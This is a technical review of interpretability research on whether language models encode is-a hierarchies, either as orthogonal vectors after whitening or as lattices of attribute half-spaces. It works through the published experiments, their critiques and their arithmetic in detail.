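Intervening on the model's activations would give stronger evidence. For example, "A dog is barking" entails "An animal is barking". If the model represents dogs as animals and uses this to predict text, then replacing the part of the activation for *dog* with the part for *fox* should lower the scores of continuations that depend on a dog, but roughly preserve the scores of those that depend only on an animal. Replacing it with the part for an alarm, or another non-living thing that can make a barking sound, should lower both. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control. The experiment assumes that researchers can find the parts for *dog* and *animal* and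 know how they are related.

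## The claim that is-a relations appear as right angles

Park and colleagues propose that a model's vector for a specific concept, such as *dog*, is the vector for a more general concept, such as *animal*, plus another vector at right angles to it. They derived this from assumptions about how concepts affect a model's output, and tested it on two models with more than 900 concepts from WordNet. Critics objected that the same right angles appear for meaningless concepts.

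The proposal concerns the last layer, where the probability of token y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). If we compare two candidate tokens, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

Adding a vector v to the activation therefore changes the log odds of y₁ against y₀ by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) for any text, and most of the argument follows from this.

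### Choosing coordinates by whitening

Training doesn't determine the angles between unembedding vectors, so claiming that two of them are at right angles requires justifying a choice of coordinates. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are an example, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover every combination of English or French with male or female. The paper proposes that causally separable concepts should be at right angles, and calls a version of the dot product that puts them at right angles a causal inner product.

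Finding this inner product by checking every pair of concepts would be impractical. Instead, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language tells us almost nothing about its gender. They then prove that the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary, narrows down the causal inner product. In practice they use a transformation called whitening:

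g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − average of γ)

Whitening moves the average word to the origin and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. A compensating change to the activations keeps the model's predictions the same.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four words and two dimensions:

| Word | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| king | (−4, 0) | (−1.41, 0) |
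| queen | (0, 2) | (0, 1.41) |
| roi | (0, −2) | (0, −1.41) |
| reine | (4, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

Before whitening, the step from *king* to *queen* is (4, 2) and the step from *king* to *roi* is (4, −2), so the cosine between the two steps is 0.6. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, 2.83 for the first and 1.41 for the second. The four words then form a square, so the two steps are at right angles. But whitening turns any four-word parallelogram into a square, whatever the words mean.

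The assumption also leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues say in the earlier paper that they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1.

Other evidence about whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a network to rewrite unembedding vectors as sums of a few learned features, and the features were meaningless without whitening. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared word vectors with human ratings and concluded that the vectors' slight departures from right angles reflect meaning, so a method that removes them may discard information. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tried and failed to align the spaces of different models by whitening each one. Concept vectors taken from activations lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little.

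### From a direction to a vector with a length

A direction has no length, so we can't subtract the direction for *animal* from the direction for *mammal* and get a definite answer. Park and colleagues obtain a length by defining a concept's direction more strictly. Adding the *animal* direction to an activation should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats or mammals over birds. If it did favour some animals over others, the direction would be a mixture of *animal* and something more specific.

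Adding the direction changes the log odds of *dog* against *cat* by its dot product with g(dog) − g(cat). This has to be zero, so *dog* and *cat* have the same dot product with the direction, and so does every other animal word. By the same argument, all the words that aren't about animals share a single lower value. Park and colleagues shift the origin so that this lower value is 0, and use the gap between the two values as the length of the vector. Writing ℓ for the resulting vector, we get

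ℓ(animal) · g(y) = |ℓ(animal)|² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by the squared length gives a membership score of 1 or 0. A model that satisfied this exactly would have sharp categories, in which a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. Park and colleagues expect training to produce scores that scatter around 1 and 0 instead, with the scatter small compared with the gap. The theorem only describes what the vectors must be like if they exist.

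### Why the right angle follows

Let *animal* be (2, 0, 0) and *mammal* be (2, 1, 0). Their squared lengths are 4 and 5, so the membership rule fixes the following dot products:

| Word | With *animal* | With *mammal* | With *mammal* − *animal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| lizard | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| carburettor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof compares the columns. Adding *mammal* − *animal* to an activation favours dogs over lizards, so this vector represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Both sides of the contrast consist of animal words, which all have the same dot product with *animal*, so adding *animal* does not affect it. Under a causal inner product, a vector that has no effect on a concept is at right angles to the vector that represents the concept. Therefore

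ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

With the numbers above, (2, 0, 0) · (0, 1, 0) = 0. The final step of the proof requires a true causal inner product, but whitening only estimates one.

Park and colleagues also prove that successive steps down a hierarchy, such as *mammal* − *animal* and *dog* − *mammal*, are at right angles. This second result is needed for the relation to be transitive. For example, if *animal* is at (2, 0, 0), *mammal* at (2, 1, 0) and *dog* at (1, 3, 0), then *dog* passes the test as a kind of *mammal*, because (2, 1, 0) · (−1, 2, 0) is 0, but fails as a kind of *animal*, because (2, 0, 0) · (−1, 3, 0) is −2. The second condition excludes this position for *dog*, while (2, 1, 3) satisfies both conditions.

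The same geometry covers categories with several options. If *bird* is at (2, 0, 1) and *fish* is at (2, −1, −1), then *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* are the corners of a triangle. All three have the same first coordinate, so the whole triangle is at right angles to *animal*. Park and colleagues represent a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors for its options. They prove that if a model can set the probabilities of the options freely, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three options and a tetrahedron for four. If the three corners lay on one line, the model could not make *fish* more likely without changing the odds of *mammal* against *bird*.

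### What the experiments measured

For each WordNet concept, Park and colleagues collected the words for that concept and every concept below it, so *dog* counts as a word for both *mammal* and *animal*. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers.

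The method estimates a concept's vector by looking for a direction along which the concept's words are far from the origin on average but close to each other. The vector's length is the words' average projection onto that direction. If the words were equally spread in all directions, the vector would be their average.

They first tested whether such vectors exist by fitting each one on 70% of a concept's words and computing membership scores for the other 30%. For most concepts, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. After they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored near 0. This is good evidence that the words for a concept, including those not used in the fitting, share a component.

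The cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Without whitening, it was not close to 0.

With a randomly chosen concept in place of the parent, the cosine was far from 0. This is what we should expect from unrelated vectors. If a and b have equal length and are at right angles to each other, then

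cos(a − b, b) = −|b|² / (√2 · |b|²) = −0.71

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which would make the child and parent vectors nearly perpendicular to each other. The theorem requires the parent vector to be perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the result.

Park and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a parent contrast to an activation. The table gives the average change in log odds between pairs of words, with the standard deviation across pairs.

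| Added contrast | Change in that contrast | Contrast one level down | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the standard deviations show that individual pairs fit it less closely. A change of 1.22 in log odds multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so adding "plant to animal" often noticeably raises or lowers the odds of a particular mammal relative to a particular reptile.

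This is also a weaker test than an ordinary intervention, because it uses no text. The change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors. The concept vectors were also fitted on all the available words, including the ones tested. The table therefore confirms a pattern among the unembedding vectors but doesn't show that earlier layers produce activations that use it.

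Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that correct log odds also don't guarantee correct probabilities. Adding a vector could preserve the odds of *dog* against *lizard* while moving most of the probability to an unrelated word. When they added a direction for third-person verbs to Gemma-3-4B, the word "to" received substantial probability at intermediate steps. They now argue that no flat geometry is sufficient, and use the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. This covariance changes with the text, whereas whitening uses a single covariance for all texts.

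### The same shapes from random concepts

Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Kayal and Schoots (2025) argued that the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. They ran the original code on new word lists. One list grouped emotion words under headings such as *joy* and *sadness*. The researchers expected opposite emotions to point in opposite directions, but their plots showed joy and sadness as roughly perpendicular. Another list had five nonsense categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated things, and it produced similar right angles and polytopes. They also obtained these shapes for animal categories after replacing the unembedding vectors with random ones.

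Their explanation begins with whitening. If a space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening would make all the word vectors perpendicular to each other, apart from a small effect of centring. Every made-up hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. For instance, let the parent be {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} and the child be {dog, sandwich, running}, and give each word its own axis with length 1. The averages are

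parent = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6)

child = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of parent and child is 3 × 1/18 = 1/6, and the dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6, so the parent is exactly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. The right angle comes entirely from the child's words being a subset of the parent's.

Gemma has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its word vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, because the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the theorem should hold approximately for arbitrary concepts too.

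The objection rules out treating the polytope's shape as evidence. Three random points in a high-dimensional space practically never lie on a line, so they form a triangle whatever they represent. Park answered that the real prediction is that all the words for one option should land near the same point when projected onto the polytope's space. In the published plots for animal categories, the words do cluster at the corners, with some scatter. This clustering is much more informative than the triangle, but the plots cover only a few familiar categories, and Park and colleagues generated the word lists with ChatGPT and checked them by hand.

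The objection is weaker for semantic opposites. Park pointed out that the emotion plot was made without estimating a vector for *joy*. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine between *sadness* and *joy* was 0.22, and the cosine between *sadness* and *sadness* − *joy* was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. A positive cosine between the two also makes sense in this framework, because both are emotions and should share whatever component represents *emotion*.

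### What splitting the words shows

Park accepted that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines, and later versions added the random parents and the shuffled vectors. The shuffled baseline partly confirmed the objection, because when Park and colleagues used all the words for each concept, the shuffled vectors also gave right angles.

Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separately chosen 70% of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The real vectors stayed at right angles, while the cosine for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, about nine standard deviations from what two random directions would give. They conclude that the right angles reflect the semantic hierarchy.

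Treating concept vectors as averages of random word vectors approximates the shuffled result. Let the parent have N words in d dimensions. When all the words are included, the parent's dot products with the child and with itself are both about d/N, so they cancel. With separate samples, the dot product with the child is still d/N on average, but the parent's dot product with itself rises to about d/(0.7N) because its average covers fewer words. The cosine is then about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. These estimates agree well with the reported value.

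Real vectors avoid this shift if the words for a concept have enough in common. Two different samples of animal words then have nearly the same average, because the sampling error is small compared with the shared component. So the split test rules out the simplest version of the objection. But much of what it establishes, that animal words share something, was already clear from the held-out membership scores.

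The right angle is evidence that the words under *mammal* belong to a coherent parent, *animal*, but it doesn't establish that *mammal* is a meaningful subdivision of *animal* or that the hierarchy has natural levels. Suppose we choose half of the animal words by tossing coins and call them a child concept. Their average would be close to the average for *animal*, plus random error that is mostly perpendicular to it, so this arbitrary child should also pass the test. In a sense that result is correct, since every word in the child names an animal. A more demanding control would shuffle words only among the children of the same parent.

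Some of the agreement also follows from arithmetic. If the children divide the parent's words between them, the parent's average is the weighted average of theirs, so their deviations from a right angle have to cancel. For example, two equally large children at (1, 1) and (3, −1) have a parent at (2, 0). The parent's dot products with the two child-minus-parent differences are −2 and 2, which average to 0 although neither angle is a right angle. An average near 0 across concepts would therefore mean little. The individual cosines are better evidence, and they also appear to be near 0 in the published plots. If so, the children of a concept score about equally on the parent's vector, and birds are on the whole about as "animal" as mammals. This regularity is real, but it needn't come from a mechanism for hierarchy, since Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language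 Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reproduce the right angles with vectors built from co-occurrence alone.

The 70% samples still overlap, because a word in the child's sample has a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample too. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied the same estimation method to mathematical structures such as *group* and *ring*, with a separate collection of texts for each concept, and did not find the right angles. This isn't a direct replication, because Gangloff used activations from whole texts instead of unembedding vectors of single words, but it suggests that the right angles may not appear when parent and child are estimated from separate material. An easy check on Gemma would be to split each parent's words in half, then estimate the parent from one half and its children from the other.

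### Whether a right angle has a direction

Two vectors at right angles to each other are in a symmetric relation, but the theorem describes something else. With *animal* at (2, 0, 0) and *mammal* at (2, 1, 0), the cosine between the two vectors is 0.89 in either order. The test in the theorem gives different results depending on which concept we treat as the parent:

- *animal* · (*mammal* − *animal*) = 0
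- *mammal* · (*animal* − *mammal*) = −1, a cosine of −0.45

So the relation is directional. The test gives 0 in both orders only if the two vectors are identical, as the second condition for a partial order requires.

However, the direction of the is-a relation comes entirely from the vectors' lengths, because the angle between them is the same in either order. The right angle makes the child the hypotenuse of a triangle, so the child, which is the more specific concept, is always longer than the parent. The cosine of the angle between them equals the parent's length divided by the child's.

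The length of a concept's vector can depend on how many words we average to get it. The average of N random whitened vectors has a length of about √(d/N), which for Gemma is 6.4 for 50 words and 3.2 for 200. A child has fewer words than its parent, so its vector would be longer even if the words were chosen at random. Meaning also contributes, because words for dogs are more alike than words for animals in general, so less cancels out when we average them. To separate the two effects, we could estimate parent and child from equal numbers of words, with none in common, and see whether the right angle still appears at the parent.

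Gangloff also tested direction with concept vectors, each made by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the concept's own average. A text about abelian groups is also about groups, but a text about groups usually isn't about abelian groups. Texts about a specific concept should therefore score higher on the general concept's vector than texts about the general concept score on the specific one's. This was true for 54 to 59% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, and every confidence interval included 50%. The vectors did reflect how far apart two concepts were in the hierarchy. A probe trained on the models' activations could also identify which objects were instances of which structures, so the models held information about direction that these averages did not capture.

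Similarity between sibling concepts is clearer evidence of semantic structure than similarity between parents and children. The word lists for *mammal* and *bird* hardly overlap, so shared words can't explain why their vectors are similar. Park and colleagues found that siblings had similar vectors in Gemma, and that shuffling removed this similarity but left much of the similarity between parents and children. This shows that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect closeness in WordNet, but closeness is symmetric, so the result isn't evidence of direction.

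The choice of coordinates remains a problem even if the right angles are real. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes the dispute as a question about "which inner product supports the orthogonality predicate". It also lists properties that survive any invertible linear change of coordinates, which include containment of one subspace in another but not right angles. Such containment is impossible when each concept has only one vector, because each vector spans only a line, and a line cannot contain a different line.

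## Concepts as sets of attributes: inclusion, intersection and union

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, represents an attribute like "can fly" as a flat boundary in a model's vector space, with flying things on one side. A concept like *eagle* is the region where several of these conditions hold at once, and one concept contains another if its region contains the other's region. Stretching or skewing the space can destroy a right angle, but it can't move a point to the other side of a boundary that is stretched or skewed with it.

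### Objects and the attributes they share

The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that derives a hierarchy from a table of objects and attributes. Here is a small table:

| | Feathers | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | yes | yes | yes |
| penguin | yes | no | yes |
| bat | no | yes | no |
| trout | no | no | yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attributes must be exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects must be exactly those that have all the attributes. The eagle and the penguin, paired with "feathers" alone, are not a formal concept, because they also share egg-laying. The table has five formal concepts:

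| Objects | Shared attributes |
|---|---|
| all four | none |
| eagle, penguin, trout | lays eggs |
| eagle, penguin | feathers, lays eggs |
| eagle, bat | flies |
| eagle | feathers, flies, lays eggs |

One formal concept falls under another if its objects are among the other's objects, which also means that it has all the other's attributes. In this table, feathers imply eggs, because both feathered animals lay eggs. Eggs don't imply feathers, because the trout lays eggs but has no feathers. The implication from feathers to eggs covers only the listed animals, and adding a rooster, which has feathers but doesn't lay eggs, would make it false.

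The intersection of two formal concepts, called their meet, contains the objects they have in common. "Flies" and "lays eggs" have only the eagle in common. The union of two formal concepts may not be a formal concept. The animals that have feathers or fly are the eagle, the penguin and the bat, but these three share no attribute, so no list of attributes picks out all three without also including the trout. The join, which is the smallest formal concept containing both, is therefore all four animals. Any two formal concepts have one meet and one join, which makes the hierarchy a lattice.

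### From attributes to half-spaces

Xiong gives each object a vector v, and each attribute a direction d and a threshold τ. The object has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ

The points that satisfy this condition form a half-space. A concept with several attributes is the intersection of their half-spaces, so adding an attribute can shrink the region but never enlarge it.

We can place the four animals in a plane, with the eagle at (3, 3), the penguin at (3, 0), the bat at (0, 3) and the trout at (1.5, 0). We define "feathers" as the region where the first coordinate is at least 2, "lays eggs" as the region where it is at least 1, and "flies" as the region where the second coordinate is at least 1. These regions reproduce the table, and the "feathers" region lies inside the "lays eggs" region.

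This works only because the two boundaries are parallel. If the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, no attribute's half-space contains another's. Feathers may still imply eggs among the actual objects, but this depends on where those objects lie and can't be determined from the attribute directions alone. Xiong uses the independent case to simplify the model, since a single shift of the origin then makes every threshold zero.

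Xiong also proves that these half-spaces always produce a lattice. But any table would produce one, as with the lattices of Gastaldi and colleagues, so evidence about language models has to come from comparing the table and its order with something independent.

### The experiments

Xiong tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on five domains from WordNet: animals (7,342 concepts), plants (7,704), foods (2,506), events (1,009) and cognition (2,802). WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o to generate between 60 and 184 for each domain, such as "has fur", and to label which concepts had them. These labels served as the ground truth for attributes, and WordNet's is-a links served as the ground truth for inclusion.

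To get a concept's vector, Xiong ran each of its WordNet synonyms through the model, averaged the last-layer activations over the tokens, and then averaged over the synonyms. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method for telling two groups apart, supplied the direction for each attribute:

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the concepts with and without the attribute, Σ₊ and Σ₋ measure how each group varies around its average, and λ is a small constant for numerical stability. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which both groups vary a lot. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores.

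The next table gives F1 scores for Llama, which penalise both false positives and misses. The "mean" baseline uses simple group averages.

| Domain | Attributes: random | Mean | Full method | Inclusion: random | Mean | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Foods | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
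| Events | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

Gemma's results were similar. Mistral did nearly as well on attributes but worse on inclusion, and for plants its score of 57.1 was below the mean baseline's 60.5. Among Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, size helped only a little with animals, plants and foods, but much more with events and cognition.

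The attribute scores are reasonable evidence that activations encode this information linearly. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, likewise found that a flat boundary could separate texts on different scientific topics in 11 models. But the scores don't show that "has fur" has a direction of its own. Xiong mentions a training set without explaining how the concepts were divided, and WordNet contains many closely related kinds. If the training set includes dozens of dog breeds, the prediction of "has fur" for a new breed will be right just because the breed is close to other dogs. Holding out whole branches of WordNet would be a stricter test.

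The random baseline is also easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction can separate 1,009 events perfectly under almost any labelling. Refitting the directions to random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did with their probes, would show how much of the score comes from this ability to fit arbitrary labels.

### What the inclusion score responds to

For inclusion, Xiong lists a concept's scores on all the attributes, which form its profile. If A has scores a₁, a₂, … and B has scores b₁, b₂, …, the degree to which A falls under B is

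inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(bₘ) σ(aₘ) / Σ φ(bₘ)

The function σ turns A's score on each attribute into a number between 0 and 1. The weight φ(b) = log(1 + exp(b)) is large for attributes that B has and small for those it lacks, so the formula measures how far A has B's attributes. Suppose *bird* scores 3 on "feathers" and −3 on "hunts", while *eagle* scores 3 on both. The inclusion of *eagle* in *bird* is 0.95, but the inclusion of *bird* in *eagle* is 0.50, so inclusion is directional.

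But Xiong first rescales every profile to length 1. With 100 attributes, a typical score is then only about 0.1 in size, and at such small values B's weights are nearly equal. The formula becomes approximately

inclusion(A in B) ≈ 0.5 + (average of A's profile) / 4 + (covariance of the two profiles) / 5.5

The second term can change the result by up to 0.025, but the third by only about 0.002. Only the third term depends on how A and B match, and it is symmetric. If the experiments followed the published formula, the direction depended almost entirely on which concept had the higher average score. Specific concepts tend to have more attributes, so this could correctly place *eagle* under *bird*, but it would also place *eagle* under *fish* if *fish* had a low average.

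Whether this matters for the reported results depends on the false pairs in the test, and Xiong doesn't explain how they were chosen or what cutoff the score had to reach. Ranking concepts by their average score could be enough to do well if the false pairs were true pairs in reverse order, and a symmetric measure of closeness could be enough if they were unrelated pairs. Separate results for reversed and unrelated pairs would distinguish these cases.

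### Intersection and union in vector space

Xiong combines two profiles by taking the smaller score on each attribute for an intersection and the larger score for a union. These rules would be right if the scores measured how strongly each *object* belonged to a concept, but for attributes they should be reversed. If "flies" has the profile (1, 0) and "lays eggs" has (0, 1), anything in their intersection must have both attributes, so the intersection's profile should be (1, 1), the larger score on each attribute. The smaller scores give (0, 0), which requires neither attribute. The published formula therefore conflicts with the paper's own definition of an intersection, although the code may not have the same problem.

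The test used 200 pairs of concepts from each domain, and each pair shared at least one descendant and one ancestor in WordNet. The method ranked every candidate concept, and its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. The method scored higher in all five domains than a baseline that averaged the two concepts' vectors, with the widest margins for animals, plants and foods.

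Most of these pairs were probably easy cases, because one concept contained the other. WordNet has 7,473 is-a links among the 7,342 animal concepts, close to the 7,341 it would have if they formed a tree, with a single parent for every concept but the top one. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one contains the other, as *canine* contains *dog*. The intersection of such a pair is the smaller concept and the union is the larger, so the test rarely required combining two concepts that partly overlap.

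The published examples are mixed. The union of *dog* and *wolf* gives *predator*, *animal* and *canine*, but the union of *eagle* and *falcon* includes *sky*. The intersection of *horse* and *zebra* gives *horse*, *pony* and *stallion*, although ponies are not zebras. Since the method always ranks some candidate first, it can't return an empty intersection.

Official languages are a better test of real overlap. The earlier paper *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) gave BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, sentences such as "The official language of Belgium is ___". It turned the model's probabilities into a yes-or-no table and derived a lattice from it. One of the resulting concepts, which nobody had defined for the model, was the set of regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. The best F1 score for assigning regions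 to concepts was 0.71, against 0.23 for a baseline that used distances between activations. As in the tests of entailment from text probabilities, though, this structure comes from the model's output and doesn't show how its activations represent it.

### Where the sharp boundary comes from

A threshold can be set halfway between the averages of two groups whether or not there is a gap between them. Suppose animals' scores for body size are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and an annotator calls those above 5 "large". The group averages are 7.5 and 2.5, so the threshold is 5 and the classifier is always right, even though the model represents size as a smooth scale. A high F1 score therefore can't show that the model sharply separates members from non-members. Xiong reports "clear margins" in plots for eight animal attributes, but an average F1 of 82.5 suggests that many concepts are on the wrong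 side of the threshold.

Moving the threshold also changes the hierarchy. If we raise the threshold for "lays eggs" from 1 to 2 in the plane example, the trout no longer qualifies. "Feathers" and "lays eggs" then apply to the same two animals, so the one-way implication becomes an equivalence and the number of formal concepts falls from five to four.

Xiong also defines a graded version, in which an object has an attribute with probability σ(α(v · d − τ)), where α controls how steep the boundary is. But building a lattice still requires a minimum probability δ, which is equivalent to moving the threshold to

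τ + log(δ / (1 − δ)) / α

With α = 1, raising δ from 50% to 90% raises every threshold by 2.2, which leaves the four animals with no attributes. Xiong notes that each δ gives a different lattice. Xiong and Staab found that the best cutoff for BERT was about 0.5 or 0.6, depending on how they rescaled the probabilities.

Atypical members cause a related problem. Xiong describes *bird* as having feathers, laying eggs and being able to fly, which excludes penguins. A strict lattice can include penguins only by dropping flight from the definition, and it then treats robins and penguins as equally good birds. Language models seem to treat membership as more graded. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared how readily models accepted typical and atypical examples in sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy at picking out the typical example was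 almost 20% higher when people considered the two examples very different in typicality.

Human judgements don't follow the standard rules for graded sets either. *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (2008) discusses an experiment by the psychologist James Hampton in which a library received a membership score of 0.95 as a building, 0.175 as a dwelling, and 0.31 as both. Under the standard rule that an intersection takes the smaller score, the score for both can't exceed 0.175. A model that reproduced these judgements would therefore break the rule.

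A concept with graded scores may still have a boundary. As *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) explains, some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that we don't know. Others call a statement "supertrue" if it holds wherever we could reasonably draw the boundary. Researchers could apply supertruth by varying every threshold over a plausible range and keeping only the inclusions that always hold. In the plane example, feathers imply eggs for any egg threshold up to 3, but the trout counts as an egg-layer only up to 1.5.

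### Boundaries that a network learns

Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder to learn the thresholds. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the simplest kind, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a learned threshold, so each feature defines a half-space. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied formal concept analysis to 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B.

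They mostly used concepts based on spelling, because these are exactly nested. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". From the features that covered at least 70% of a concept, they chose the one with the fewest tokens. Only 0.8% of the 58,104 nested pairs kept their order. In 39% of pairs, both concepts had the same feature, and in 29%, neither feature contained the other. "Tw" could end up under "w" instead of "t", because features for letters responded to a letter near the start of a token, not only in first place. For intersections, the feature for "A and B" matched the overlap of the features for A and B in at most 4% of cases.

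Starting from the features gave a better match. In some pairs, one feature's tokens fell mostly within another's, as when features for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. When the broader feature was active on under 1% of all tokens, 70% of such pairs passed a test for being hyponym and hypernym. When it was active on over 10%, only 3% passed. The directions of the paired features were nearly at right angles, so, as with linearly independent half-spaces, the containment came from which tokens occur and not from the directions themselves.

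Even with learned boundaries, Zhang and colleagues had to choose a threshold, which they set at 70% coverage. Requiring 100% would have guaranteed that every nested pair kept its order, but in 96% of pairs no feature covered the whole of the larger concept. Their results are mainly about the spelling of isolated tokens, so they don't directly contradict Xiong's results on meaning. They also tried a few categories based on meaning, such as weekdays within *time*, and these did somewhat better, but only 12% of those pairs stayed nested.

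## Testing whether a model knows which word is the more general

When a language model processes a sentence containing *dog* and *animal*, its activations may reflect that the words are related but not which one is more general. Diera and Scherp (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* by training probes on sentences that contained both words, then swapping the words.

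The dataset contains 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. Each pair appears in three separate sentences, "The word A relates to B", "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together", which gives 15,000 examples. None of these sentences indicates which word is more general, so the probe has to get that from the model. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so a probe could not succeed just by memorising that *animal* is usually the general word.

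Diera and Scherp tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they averaged the activations of all the tokens in a sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five kinds of pair. At the best layers of Llama, accuracy was 0.98 for antonyms, 0.84 for hyponyms, 0.75 for hypernyms and 0.74 for synonyms, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Accuracy changed only moderately from layer to layer, so no single layer seems to hold the information.

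### Swapping the words and inverting the label

The paper is inconsistent about which order counts as hypernymy. Its overview of the data gives *dog* → *animal* as the hypernym pair, but its example of the reversal test labels "The word animal relates to dog" as hypernymy. Here, as in the reversal example, "hypernymy" means that the general word comes first and "hyponymy" means that it comes last.

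After the swap, "The word animal relates to dog" becomes "The word dog relates to animal", and the correct label changes from hypernymy to hyponymy. If a probe detects direction, its prediction should change too. Unrelated pairs are a control because they remain unrelated after the swap. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer before and after swapping.

| Original label | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
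|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Unrelated | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Llama's averaged activations clearly carry information about which word is in which place. If they didn't, the probe would give the same answer before and after the swap, and every hypernymy pair it had right would become wrong. With 88% right before the swap, it could get at most 12% right afterwards. This limit isn't exact, because the best layer often differed between the two versions, but 81% and 65% are far above it.

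Diera and Scherp conclude that models encode the hierarchy in a biased way that favours hypernymy over hyponymy. But swapping also inverts the label, so the 0.65 measures how often the probe recognised *hypernymy* in pairs that had started out as hyponymy. Here are the Llama figures again, arranged by what the probe had to recognise:

| Correct answer | Pairs from the hypernymy set | Pairs from the hyponymy set |
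|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (general word first) | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Hyponymy (general word last) | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Averaged over both sets, the probe did better on hyponymy (0.85) than on hypernymy (0.77). It also did better when a set's pairs were in the same order as in training, particularly for the hyponymy set. This suggests that the two sets contain different kinds of words, and that the probe partly learned to tell the sets apart.

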